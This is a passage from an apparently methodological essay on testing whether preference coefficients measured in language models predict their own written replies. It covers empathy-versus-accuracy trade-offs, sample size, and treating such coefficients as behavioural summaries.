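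The third test needs questions that force a trade-off. With unlimited space, a model can be both thorough and sympathetic, but in a 60-word reply every sympathetic sentence leaves less room for information. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply can score both attributes. All the models should be able to answer the questions correctly when asked for the facts alone, because a model that favours accuracy will still make mistakes about facts it hasn't learned. The test can't cover price, since a model doesn't set the fee for its reply.

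The number of models limits what the third test can show. With six chatbots, as in the study by Yi and colleagues, the rank correlation between coefficients and replies would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher could get more data by giving each model several system prompts and checking whether the coefficients and the replies change together.

A failure in the third test would not undermine the other two claims. Companies also use models to grade replies and choose between them. How a model picks between finished texts matters for those jobs, even if it writes differently from the texts it picks.

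### Coefficients without an inner preference

A model could pass all three tests without having anything like a human preference. Many researchers set aside the question of whether models have such preferences. Oh and colleagues grant that models might not have preferences in the way people do, and define a preference by the model's choices and scores. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them avoid the question of whether models are conscious. On this view, a coefficient summarises behaviour. A hospital can use that summary to judge whether a chatbot will sacrifice accuracy for a comforting tone, provided the summary predicts the chatbot's replies, whatever produces them.

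If a model really prefers empathy, that preference should appear in its choices between descriptions, its choices between texts and its own writing. But if the coefficient is just a summary of the choices that produced it, there is no reason to expect it to hold beyond that kind of choice. For now it is safer to treat the coefficient as a summary, because GPT-4o's ranking of the features of a good summary was close to people's when it judged summaries but almost unrelated to theirs when it wrote them.
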